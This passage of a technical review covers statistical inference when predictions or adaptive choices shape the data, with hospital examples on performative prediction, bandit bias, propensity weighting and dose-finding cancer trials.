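| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row describes a new drug for people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would lose a model that was helping patients. The table omits the model's accuracy on the old records, which van Amsterdam and colleagues stress offers no protection against harm.

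They prove that a model calibrated on the old records remains calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment stayed the same or does not affect the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model is miscalibrated after deployment because it predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. This miscalibration shows that the model had an effect, but not whether the effect was good.

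Retraining removes even that signal. The new model predicts 60% and 20%, and the centre treats the same patients as before, so the predictions stay calibrated and the model is performatively stable. As in the ECMO example, nobody can tell from the recent records that treatment would have doubled the untreated patients' chance of survival.

Few hospitals fit the theorem's assumptions exactly, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others. The table may not apply when past treatment was mixed in this way or when the model is finer-grained. Like Balcarcel and colleagues, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial of the model itself.

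### What recorded predictions can reveal

A hospital that wants to choose its next model needs to know how outcomes respond to predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when existing records identify this response. The quantity they want is the average outcome for patients with features $x$ if the hospital were to show the staff a prediction $\hat y$, whatever its current model says:

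$$M(x,\hat y)=E[\,Y\mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\,].$$

The "do" marks an intervention, so the expression describes what would happen if someone set the prediction to $\hat y$. This can differ from what happened to the patients whose illness led them to receive $\hat y$.

Most models are deterministic, so patients with the same features always get the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that $M$ is then not identified without further assumptions. In the first hospital example, every patient in the group eventually gets a prediction of 26.7%, and 26.7% come to harm. If warnings do nothing, the risk without a warning is also 26.7%. If each point of predicted risk prevents half a point of harm, the risk without a warning is 40%, and if each point prevents a full point, it is 53.3%. The records fit all three cases equally well. Comparing patients who got different predictions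 doesn't show which case is true, because those patients also differ in how ill they are. This is a failure of overlap in which the prediction is the action.

Random variation in the predictions makes their effect on harm identifiable again. Suppose the hospital shows a predicted risk of 20% for a randomly chosen half of the group and 40% for the other half, and the harm rates are 30% and 20%. Between those two predictions, each extra percentage point of predicted risk prevents half a percentage point of harm on average. This identifies the harm rate only for those two predictions. To learn the risk without a warning, the hospital must either leave some patients without one or assume that the harm rate follows a straight line down to a prediction of zero.

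The second condition requires no randomness, but the deployed model must be more complicated than the real relationship between features and harm. Suppose that without warnings, harm rises linearly with the severity of the illness, while the model's predictions follow a curve. Any bend in the observed harm rate must then come from the predictions. If the predictions bend upwards by ten points and the harm rate bends downwards by five, each point of warning again prevents half a point of harm. This works only if the effect of the prediction adds to the effect of the illness in a known form. If the effect of the illness is also curved, the method wrongly attributes that curve to the warnings.

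A prediction's effect can also be identified when the model has only a few possible outputs. For example, staff may see only a "high risk" label on patients whose scores are above a cut-off. Patients just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally ill, so any jump in the harm rate there is the effect of the label. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It identifies the effect for patients near the cut-off, and for everyone else only if the label has the same effect on all patients.

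Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census records of income, with simulated reactions to predictions and 200,000 training examples. When none of the conditions held, giving the learning program the old predictions as an extra input made it worse at forecasting outcomes under a new model, because it attributed the whole outcome to the old prediction. With random noise, extra complexity or rounding in the old predictions, it did about as well as a program trained on data from the new model, and a small amount of noise was enough to achieve this.

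All three conditions require the hospital to store the prediction that staff saw, which standard datasets seldom include. They also assume that one patient's prediction doesn't affect another patient. On a ward with too few nurses, a warning about one patient may leave less time for others, so the effect of a single warning would differ from the effect of warning about everyone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing a model gradually, since conclusions about very different models depend more on the assumptions.

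### Confidence under feedback

Even a hospital that only wants the stable prediction has to estimate it from a limited number of patients. Each retrained model contains sampling error, which changes the staff's behaviour and so passes into the next round's data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence intervals that allow for this, extending a 2025 paper with the same main title. With a single parameter and the same number of patients in each round, their formula for the variance of the estimate is

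$$V_{t+1}=G'^2\,V_t+\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance due to the latest sample and $G'$ is the change in the retrained prediction per unit change in the deployed one. In the first hospital example $G'$ is −0.5, so the variance settles at $\Sigma/(1-0.25)$, a third more than the latest sample alone would suggest. With 1,000 patients per round, the correct margin of error at 95% confidence is 3.2 percentage points. An analyst who considered only the latest round would report 2.7, and the interval would contain the stable prediction about 91% of the time.

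Gao and colleagues measured the same error in 10,000 simulations of a lending market with strong feedback. After 20 rounds of retraining, nominal 95% intervals that left out inherited error contained the stable value 92.1% of the time, and those from the new method contained it 96.6% of the time. Intervals from a single round of training contained it only 4.4% of the time, although they were valid for the value they estimated, which was the result of one retraining with unlimited data. In another test, a program learned whether to send questions to the fast or slow mode of a small language model by training on the winners among its earlier choices. The feedback was mild, and one-round intervals contained the stable value 84.9% of the time.

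Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study conformal prediction, which offers a different kind of guarantee. It gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that contains the real one with, say, 95% probability. If the only outcomes are harm and no harm, a set containing both is always valid but uninformative, like an upper bound of 100%. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that once the reaction to predictions can be as strong as one for one, no method with a fixed number of patients can guarantee sets that are both valid at the stable point and informative.

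Their proof again uses two worlds. In one, the harm rate is always slightly above the prediction, and in the other slightly below, except near 0% and 100%. If the gap is 0.1 percentage points, retraining eventually stabilizes the harm rate at 99.9% in the first world and 0.1% in the second. Yet under any given prediction, the two harm rates differ by at most 0.2 points. However many patients the hospital has, a small enough gap makes the worlds indistinguishable, even though their correct sets are opposites. This is compatible with Perdomo's proof that calibrated predictions always exist, because a calibrated prediction of 50% doesn't have to rule anything out.

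With weaker reactions, informative guarantees are possible but take more data than they would with no reaction. If $L$ is the strength of the reaction, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 at $L=0.5$ and 100 at $L=0.9$. This is because a harm rate of $a+Lf$, where $f$ is the predicted rate, has its stable point at $a/(1-L)$, so at $L=0.9$ an error of one point in $a$ becomes an error of ten points in the stable point.

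This worst case arises when predictions reinforce themselves. In the hospital where warnings prevent harm, the stable point is $a/1.5$, and an error of one point shrinks to two-thirds of a point. The hospital can count on this only if it knows beforehand that warnings don't raise the risk. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) presents a method for limiting harm more directly. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the method adjusts a decision threshold so that a chosen average loss stays below a limit at every step of retraining, and it too needs a bound on how strongly that loss responds to the threshold.

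The strength of the reaction is usually unknown. When Gao and colleagues have no formula for it, they estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data.

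## Statistical studies of adaptive experiments

Averages can mislead even when predictions change nothing and hospitals record every outcome correctly. Suppose a new drug harms 20% of patients, and many hospitals each prescribe it until the first harm and then drop it. If the true rate is $p$, a hospital drops the drug after exactly $n$ patients with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ and records a harm rate of $1/n$. The average of the recorded rates is

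$$\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

which is about 40%, twice the true rate. One hospital in five records 100%. But if the hospitals add up all their harms and all their patients, they find one harm for every five patients, which is correct.

The average of the rates gives a hospital that treated one patient as much influence as one that treated 20, and the hospitals with the worst luck treated the fewest. A result by Wang and colleagues puts this in a formula. If $N$ is the number of times an agent took an action and $\bar X$ is the recorded average, then

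$$E[\bar X]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,\bar X)}{E[N]},$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean. Any agent that takes an action less often after bad results makes $N$ and $\bar X$ move together, so its averages are biased. Pooling removes the bias, but a hospital with a single program has nothing to pool.

### Which way the averages lean

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the recorded average reward of each option is too low in expectation if the agent's choices meet two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an option after a poor average, it must also choose it after a better one, other things being equal. Second, if the agent passes over an option, that option's past results must not affect its choice among the others. The exception is an option whose results don't affect how many times the agent chooses it. The bias arises because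 further trials correct a lucky start, but an option with an unlucky start gets few of them, which is known as the hot stove effect. When the reward is the absence of harm, this bias makes the recorded harm rate too high on average.

Their smallest example has three rounds. In hospital terms, one patient gets drug A, one gets drug B, and the third gets whichever did better, or A if they tie. If the harm rates are $a$ and $b$, the recorded rate for A is too high by $\tfrac12 a(1-a)(1-b)$ on average. With both rates at 20%, A's recorded rate averages 26.4% and B's 21.6%. The error is larger for A because A's first result determines which drug the third patient gets whenever B's patient is unharmed (80% of the time), while B's first result determines it only when A's patient is harmed (20% of the time).

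Better exploration can remove the bias in the best option's average. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with three options and 500 rounds. Under an algorithm that favours options it has tried less, this bias soon faded. Under a greedy algorithm it levelled off, because in some runs the algorithm stopped choosing the best option after a bad start and never corrected its average.

The theorem concerns the quantity that the agent tries to increase, and harm may increase with it. For example, an app might recommend an alarming video that half of viewers click on, with every click doing harm. The app is designed to maximise clicks, so it drops the video after the first viewer who doesn't click. By the formula at the start of this section, the recorded share of viewers who don't click averages 69%, so the recorded harm rate averages 31%, when the true rate is 50%. An analyst has to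 know what the agent was optimising before correcting a harm rate for this kind of bias.

### How large the bias is

The algorithms that Wang and colleagues analyse include UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), one of the best known. In round $t$, UCB1 chooses the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has already chosen that option. The bonus makes UCB1 more likely to choose options it has rarely tried.

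The bias depends on how the option compares with the others. For an option clearly worse than the best, the bias is on the order of the standard error squared, so the small number of observations causes much more error than the bias does. For a single best option, the bias is smaller still. But when several options tie for best, the algorithm keeps switching between them in response to chance, and the bias is nearly as large as the standard error. The ratio of the two shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$ over $T$ rounds.

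In one example, UCB1 chooses among three options with the same mean reward, and the rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.99. After 1,000 rounds, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 6.8% chance of wrongly concluding that an option's mean reward is below its true value. After 10,000 rounds, the chance is still 6.6%. The opposite test, by the same formula, errs about 3.2% of the time after 1,000 rounds. If reward means the absence of harm, false alarms are therefore more common than the nominal 5% and false reassurance is less common, so an ordinary upper limit on harm is slightly more cautious than necessary. For the app rewarded for clicks, false reassurance would be too common and false alarms would be rarer.

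The overall error rate of a two-sided interval doesn't reveal the problem. The misses fall mostly on one side, but the rate stays close to 5% because fewer misses on the other side offset the extra ones.

### Why ordinary intervals fail

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the average following a bell curve of predictable width, but adaptive choice can change both the shape and the width. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show this with a trial of two equally good treatments. For the first half, the trial assigns patients by a fair coin. It then gives 90% of the remaining patients the treatment that looks better. A treatment that is ahead at half-time gets about 70% of all patients, and one that is behind gets about 30%. The recorded average for each treatment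 is biased downward by about a fifth of the standard error that an even split would give. Across repeated trials, the distribution of each average is a mixture of a narrow curve from runs in which the treatment was ahead at half-time and a wide one from runs in which it was behind.

The standard interval works in the long run if the number of times the algorithm takes each action becomes predictable, a property called stability. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (Fan, Tan and Wei, 2025) reports that UCB has this property and ordinary Thompson sampling does not. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. If two drugs are equally good, it may give most patients one drug in one run and the other drug in the next. Stability guarantees an accurate interval only in the long run, which is why Wang and colleagues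 still find errors after 10,000 rounds of UCB1.

Stability doesn't guarantee precision. Fan and colleagues prove that for LinUCB, a version of UCB that assumes reward depends linearly on an action's features, the coefficient estimates follow a bell curve, but their error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary experiment. The error shrinks more slowly because the algorithm soon concentrates on actions close to the best one and learns slowly about other directions.

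### Weighting by propensity

An analyst who knows the propensities can remove the bias entirely. Let $y_t$ be 1 if patient $t$ comes to harm and 0 otherwise, and let $g_t(a)$ be the propensity of action $a$ for that patient. The inverse-propensity estimate of the harm rate of $a$ is

$$\hat H(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{g_t(a)}\,y_t .$$

The patient receives $a$ with probability $g_t(a)$, and the formula divides the outcome by $g_t(a)$. These factors cancel, so each term equals the harm rate in expectation, whatever happened before. The formula divides the sum by the total number of patients, which is not random, whereas the ordinary average divides by the number who happened to receive $a$. To evaluate a new policy $\pi$ instead of a single action, the analyst replaces the weight $1/g_t(a)$ with $\pi(a_t)/g_t(a_t)$ and sums over all patients, whichever action they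 received.

Weighting makes the estimate much less stable. In the two-stage trial, a patient in the second half gets a weight of 1.1 if the treatment was ahead and 10 if it was behind. The second half therefore contributes nine times as much variance when the treatment was behind as when it was ahead.

The estimate can also look far more certain than it is. Suppose a hospital's old policy took a risky action with a propensity of 1%, in 10 of 1,000 cases, and none of the 10 ended in harm. The inverse-propensity estimate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But ten harmless cases are weak evidence. By the arithmetic used for the Utah refills, the 95% upper limit on the action's harm rate is about 26%. A new policy that takes the action half the time could therefore cause harm in about 13% of cases from that action alone. The other 990 cases don't help unless the hospital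 assumes that the actions have something in common. One harm among the ten would have had a weight of 100 and raised the estimate from 0% to 10%.

Large weights can be a problem even when most weights are small. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that gives a novel treatment to most people with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the novel treatment are then 5, but a few could be 1,000. Older methods that allow for the largest possible weight produce needlessly wide intervals, so the paper bases its intervals on the variation in the data. This helps when estimating the average over everyone, but the hospital still needs more cases from the high-risk group to learn the harm rate within it.

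None of these methods works with UCB1, which has no randomness.

### Weights that settle the variance

Hadad and colleagues keep the propensities but change how much each patient counts. Their estimate is

$$\hat H_w(a)=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad \Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{g_t(a)}\,(y_t-\hat m_t),$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a prediction of the harm rate from earlier patients. A good prediction reduces the variance, and a poor one does not bias $\Gamma_t$. The variance of $\Gamma_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/g_t$. If $w_t=\sqrt{g_t}$, each patient adds the same amount to the variance of the weighted sum, whichever way the trial went. In large samples, the estimate divided by its standard error then follows the standard bell curve. In return, the method accepts a small bias that disappears as the data grow, and it needs propensities that don't fall too fast.

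Hadad and colleagues simulated three options with continuous outcomes under a version of Thompson sampling. They kept each option's probability of being chosen in round $t$ at or above $\tfrac13 t^{-0.7}$, and ran up to 100,000 rounds, repeating the simulation 100,000 times. The average outcomes of neighbouring options differed by 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the random noise ranged from −1 to 1.

| Method | Result |
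|---|---|
| Ordinary average with a standard interval | Far too many misses when the gap was small or zero |
| Propensity weighting with equal $w_t$ | No bias, but large errors and wide intervals |
| Adaptive weights | Roughly correct coverage, with the narrowest results from a scheme that discounts low-propensity cases more heavily |
| Ordinary average with a confidence sequence | Valid, but often wide |

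With the largest gap, the worst option received only about 50 of the 100,000 observations, yet the bell curve was already a good approximation. This does not hold for rare harms. If an action has a true harm rate of 1%, there is a 60% chance that 50 trials show no harm. Every $y_t$ for that action is then zero, and so is every prediction based on them, so the adaptively weighted interval shrinks to the single point 0%. A confidence sequence that bets on no harm gives an upper limit of 5.8% for the same 50 trials.

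Weights can cause another problem when the analyst fits the wrong model. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome at dose $x$ is $6x^2$ plus noise, but the analyst fits a straight line. The best line has a slope of 3 over doses from 0 to 0.5 and a slope of 9.6 over doses from 0.6 to 1. If the outcome measures damage, the line fitted to the low doses predicts damage of 2.8 at a dose of 1, where the true mean is 6.

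An analyst can choose weights purely to reduce variance only if the model is correct, because under a wrong model, changing the weights changes which line the method estimates. Leiner and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to name a fixed policy first, weight the data by that policy's probabilities divided by the actual propensities, and handle the variance separately. On data partly simulated from a study of osteoarthritis patients, their intervals were valid, while existing adaptive methods failed. Their interval still describes the best straight line under the chosen policy, and that line may be a poor guide to harm at any particular dose.

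### Watching a new policy while the old one runs

A hospital may want to check a new policy's estimated harm rate every night and switch to it as soon as the evidence is good enough. Hadad and colleagues' intervals hold only at a sample size fixed beforehand. Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead build confidence sequences from weighted outcomes, which let the hospital check the results as often as it likes, even while the old program keeps learning. Their method can also bound the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the average, which would let a hospital limit both the severity and the frequency of harm.

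The guarantee requires known propensities and overlap at every step. It allows patients and harm rates to change over time, but only for reasons unrelated to the program's past actions, such as a new strain of infection. If warnings change how staff treat later patients, the interval no longer describes what would have happened if the hospital had used the new policy from the start. When harm rates drift, the sequence covers their average over the period so far, so a drug that was safe in spring and dangerous in autumn could still have a low average harm rate.

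### Running the experiment again on a computer

Methods that hold for every possible algorithm have to allow for algorithms the hospital didn't use. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, calculate a confidence interval for one option's mean using the hospital's actual algorithm. They assume a value for the mean, simulate the whole experiment many times, and check whether the recorded average would be unusual. The interval contains every value for which the recorded average would not be unusual.

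Knowing the stopping rule helps, as the example of hospitals that drop a drug at the first harm shows. Suppose one of them dropped the drug after the tenth patient. For a harm rate $p$, the chance of nine or more harmless cases before the first harm is $(1-p)^9$. This falls below 5% when $p$ exceeds 28%, so the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 28%. An analyst who treated the data as one harm in a fixed sample of ten would get an upper limit of 39%. Both limits are valid, but the one that uses the stopping rule is much tighter.

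With several options, the simulation also needs values for the options not under study, and using their recorded averages can fail. When two drugs are equally good, a tiny difference determines which one the algorithm chooses more often, and the error in a recorded average is as large as that difference. The simulated experiments then favour one drug more often than real ones would. Cho and colleagues slightly raise the estimates for the other options, which they call simulation with optimism. The simulated algorithm then switches away from the option under study more readily, so the simulation accounts for runs in which that option got few trials.

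Their method works for UCB and for trials that explore first and then commit to one option, neither of which propensity weighting can handle. In tests on artificial data and a political survey experiment, it achieved the desired coverage with intervals up to 50% narrower than those of other methods, with the largest gains for options the algorithm had rarely chosen. The guarantee holds only in large samples and requires the number of trials of every option to keep growing, so it does not cover a drug that a program has permanently abandoned.

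A hospital might also ask how much harm the learning program itself causes, including harm to patients while it learns. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*. Running the same program twice on similar patients can give quite different totals, because chance results early on affect later choices. In 20,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each, the standard formula for the uncertainty of the overall average failed under both Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the option that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. Praharaj and colleagues estimate each option's outcomes from the data, simulate the program on those estimates, and widen the resulting confidence interval to allow for errors in them. Their intervals kept the stated coverage where standard ones fell short, including in a test based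 on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys. The method can evaluate a black-box program, as long as the data come from a policy that explored enough.

### Performing well and measuring well

All these methods use whatever data the agent produces, and a better agent produces less data about bad actions. Statisticians measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. For a hospital that only wants to avoid harm, regret is the number of extra patients harmed.

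Suppose an established drug harms 5% of patients and a newer one harms 10%. Measuring the newer drug's harm rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 patients and causes about 11 more harms than the established drug would. A standard error of one point takes 900 patients and causes 45 extra harms. Halving the standard error therefore quadruples the extra harms, called the regret, so the squared error times the regret stays the same.

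Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that no design avoids this kind of trade-off in the worst case. Their argument is a milder version of the two-worlds proof for abandoned actions. An agent with low regret rarely prescribes the worse drug, so its records provide little evidence for telling apart two slightly different harm rates for that drug. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) states the limit as a lower bound, with expected error at least of the order of one over the regret.

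With many standard algorithms, regret grows only like the logarithm of the number of patients. Increasing that number from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm, so the worse drug gets about twice as many patients and its standard error falls by 29%. If the hospital gave each drug to a fixed share of patients, the standard error would fall by 97%.

Simchi-Levi and Wang also design experiments on the boundary, where neither precision nor harm can be improved without worsening the other. The hospital picks a point on that boundary by deciding how much harm to accept for more precision. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* extends the design to trials that must treat patients in a few large batches. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) examines a related trade-off when one person's treatment affects other people, and Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi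 (2025) show another when the experiment must also protect participants' privacy.

Reducing bias also requires more regret. For the UCB family, Wang and colleagues find that the bias, measured in standard errors, is inversely proportional to the square root of the regret for every option except a single best one, so halving the bias requires four times the regret.

### When harm rates drift

So far, a hospital that has measured a drug's harm rate can stop measuring. If the rate changes over time, old data go stale. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, published in October, work out what it costs to know the present difference between each option and a reference option. They assume a known limit on how fast the average outcomes can change. If that limit allows a change of at most $L$ over the whole experiment, at a bounded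 speed, keeping the intervals for $K$ options no wider than $w$ adds regret of the order of

$$\frac{K}{w^2}\left(1+\frac{L}{w}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Each round of measurement takes about $1/w^2$ observations per option. The data remain useful until the outcomes could have moved by about $w$, so the agent needs a first round and then about $L/w$ more.

If harm rates could change by 20 percentage points over a year and the hospital wants intervals five points wide, it needs about five rounds of measurement. For intervals half as wide, it needs nine rounds with four times as many patients in each, or about seven times as many patients in all. Sahu and Wells prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even when the same option is best throughout. A program that must report the current harm rates of the other options has to keep trying them, though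 it could ignore them if its only goal were to perform well.

Their algorithm, TRACE, reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. An extended version keeps the same worst-case guarantee but explores less while its forecasts are accurate. It still requires advance knowledge of how abruptly the rates could change, and Sahu and Wells show that an agent with low regret can't always learn this from its data. Even if the rates never change, an interval that allows for abrupt changes may have to stay wide, because the agent has too few recent observations of the worse options to rule out such changes.

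## Clinical trials that adapt to toxicity and response

Medicine has the longest experience of learning about harm while trying to avoid it. When doctors test a new cancer drug, they don't know which doses are dangerous, and they can find out only by treating patients.

A *phase I* cancer trial usually has only 10 to 40 patients. The first patients get a low dose, and their results help decide the dose for the next ones. The relevant harm is *dose-limiting toxicity* (DLT), which Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, describe as an adverse event, specified beforehand, serious enough for doctors to rule out higher doses for that patient or consider stopping treatment. The aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, with a target DLT rate usually between 20% and 33%.

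### Three designs and twelve patients

Suppose a drug has four doses with true DLT rates of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The target rate is 30%, so dose 3 is the right one. Twelve patients arrive in a fixed order. Patients 4 and 6 would have a DLT at dose 2 or higher, patients 8 and 11 at dose 3 or higher, and patients 2 and 10 only at dose 4. The other six would tolerate every dose.

The *3+3 rule* treats three patients at a time. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a DLT. If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, the trial moves to a lower dose and never returns to the one that failed. Brock and colleagues cite reviews finding that more than 90% of dose-finding trials in cancer use this rule or a similar one. The rule has no explicit target DLT rate, and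 a dose with a true rate of 30% fails 51% of the time.

*Up-and-down* designs date from the 1940s. In one common version, the dose goes down after every dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and up after two patients in a row tolerate it. The doses then hover around the one with a DLT rate of 29.3%, because at that rate two patients in a row avoid a DLT half the time. Oron and Flournoy (2024) report in *Up-and-Down* that such designs are standard in explosives testing and sensory research and popular in anaesthesiology. They are rare in cancer trials, according to *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*.

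The *continual reassessment method*, or CRM, fits a curve to all the results so far. In its commonest form,

$$P(\text{DLT at dose }u)=\phi_u^{\,\theta}.$$

The statistician supplies a prior for $\theta$ and a guess $\phi_u$ at each dose's rate. A larger $\theta$ makes every dose safer. After each patient, Bayes' rule updates $\theta$, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is nearest the target. In this example, the guesses equal the true rates, so the model is exactly right at $\theta=1$. The prior is exponential with a mean of 1, and the trial can climb only one dose at a time. The first three patients tolerate doses 1, 2 and 3, which raises the estimate of $\theta$ to 1.73 and brings the estimated rate for dose 4 to 30%. Patient 4 gets dose 4 and reacts. Patient 5 tolerates dose 3, and the estimated rates are then 19% for dose 3 and 39% for dose 4. Dose 4 is slightly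 closer to the target, so patient 6 gets it and also reacts. Every later patient gets dose 3.

| Design | Doses for patients 1 to 12 (× marks a DLT) | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 1, 1, 1, 2×, 2, 2×, 1, 1, 1, then the trial ends | 1 |
| Up-and-down | 1, 1, 2, 2×, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4×, 3 | 3 |
| CRM | 1, 2, 3, 4×, 3, 4×, 3, 3×, 3, 3, 3×, 3 | 3 |

The analyst then calculates the recommended dose from the up-and-down trial's results. One of four patients reacted at dose 2 and none of three at dose 3. Since a higher dose should not be safer, the analyst pools these two doses, which gives a rate of one in seven, and draws a line from that rate at dose 3 up to the single reaction at dose 4. The line crosses 30% just above dose 3.

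The CRM gave eight patients the right dose and the up-and-down design gave it to three, but the CRM also led to four DLTs, compared with two under the up-and-down design. Even at the right dose, the CRM's two DLTs in eight patients are compatible with a true rate of up to 60% at 95% confidence, if we treat the eight as a fixed sample. The order in which patients arrive also matters. If patients 4 and 6 changed places with patients 9 and 12, the 3+3 rule would recommend dose 2.

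### Settling early

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, found that the order in which patients enter a trial has an especially strong effect in designs that always give the estimated best dose. The first few patients largely determine which dose such a trial settles on, and the dose then stays the same because each new patient adds little to the data already in the model. Azriel and colleagues' theorem shows that such a trial may never settle on the correct dose.

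In Oron and Flournoy's simulations of 30-patient trials, designs of this type treated on average 10 to 25% more patients at acceptable doses than the up-and-down design did, but that number varied about twice as much from trial to trial. Both researchers favour up-and-down designs. A drug developer who runs many trials might reasonably prefer the better average, though the patients in a single trial have more reason to care about the variation.

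Oron and Hoff describe two real trials that show what can go wrong. In one, published in 2004, six patients tolerated the third of six dose levels, and the continual reassessment method then assigned the next group to dose 6, where three of four had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Five of six patients then had DLTs at dose 4, as did three of six when the trial returned to dose 3. In total, half of the 22 patients had a DLT. The doctors recommended dose 3, although the model's estimate by then pointed to dose 2, which no patient had received.

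In the other trial, 16 patients had tolerated the four lowest of 15 doses when the researchers skipped to dose 7. Both patients at dose 7 had DLTs, yet the model recommended dose 9. Because the model had only one parameter, the 16 good results at low doses outweighed the two bad ones at dose 7. The researchers halted the trial, switched to a model with two parameters and continued at dose 6.

Rules without a model can be just as rigid. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) gives the example of a trial in which one of two patients has a toxic reaction at dose 2. The trial then stays at dose 1, no matter how many patients tolerate it.

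### Toxicity rates that lean outwards

Because an agent usually drops an action after bad results, its record tends to overstate the action's harm. Dose-finding is different, since a trial leaves a low dose after *good* results. Under the 3+3 rule, a dose gets a second group of three only if exactly one of the first three patients reacts. If the true rate is $p$, the average recorded rate on the first visit to a dose is off by

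$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)^2(3p-1).$$

The bias is negative when $p$ is below one-third and positive when it is above. The average estimate is 7.2% for a true rate of 10%, 29.3% for 30%, and 63.8% for 60%.

*Adjusting for Bias Induced by Informative Dose Selection Procedures* (Flournoy and Oron, 2018) shows that the covariance formula for adaptive averages also gives the bias in dose-finding. In both up-and-down designs and the CRM, there is almost no bias near the target, but exaggeration grows on both sides of it. The bias tends to be worse for the CRM because its choice of dose depends more strongly on past results.

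The bias therefore does little damage to the search for the right dose. It matters more to anyone who uses the trial to judge other doses. The record makes low doses look safer than they are, and high doses more dangerous. Many trials also have a rule for excluding doses that look too toxic, and Oron and Flournoy warn that these rules tend to be too strict because they ignore the bias. Their simple correction adds one imaginary patient to each dose, who reacts with the target probability $\Gamma$. If $T$ of $N$ patients react, the corrected rate is

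$$\frac{T+\Gamma}{N+1}.$$

With a target of 30%, two reactions in two patients give an estimated rate of 77% instead of 100%, and no reactions in three patients give 7.5% instead of zero. Even so, the paper advises against using a trial that targets one rate to estimate a very different one.

### What a small trial cannot show

Correcting the bias does not help with rare harms. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of three", which drug safety staff use as a shortcut for the arithmetic applied to the Utah refills. If none of $n$ patients has a given side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For 30 patients that limit is 10%, and all 30 would have to be on the same dose. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 would not appear in 74% of trials with 30 patients.

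More patients would tighten that limit, but the trial would still miss harm that appears after the counting period ends. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, which release a brake on the immune system, often cause side effects after the usual four-week window for DLTs. *Lessons From the Development of the Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Oncology* found that no phase I trial of drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1 reached a maximum tolerated dose. Later trials of checkpoint inhibitors used from 50% to 400% of the dose recommended in phase I. *Analyses of selected safety endpoints in phase 1 and late-phase clinical trials* found that in 7 of 15 later trials of these drugs, the most common side effects did not match those in the corresponding phase I trials.

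The designs also assume that harm and benefit rise with the dose. Brock and colleagues checked this in 115 published reports from 2008 to 2014. They fitted a flexible curve to each set of doses, 155 for DLTs and 93 for tumour response. Most of the DLT curves rose, but the response curves were mostly flat, even for chemotherapy.

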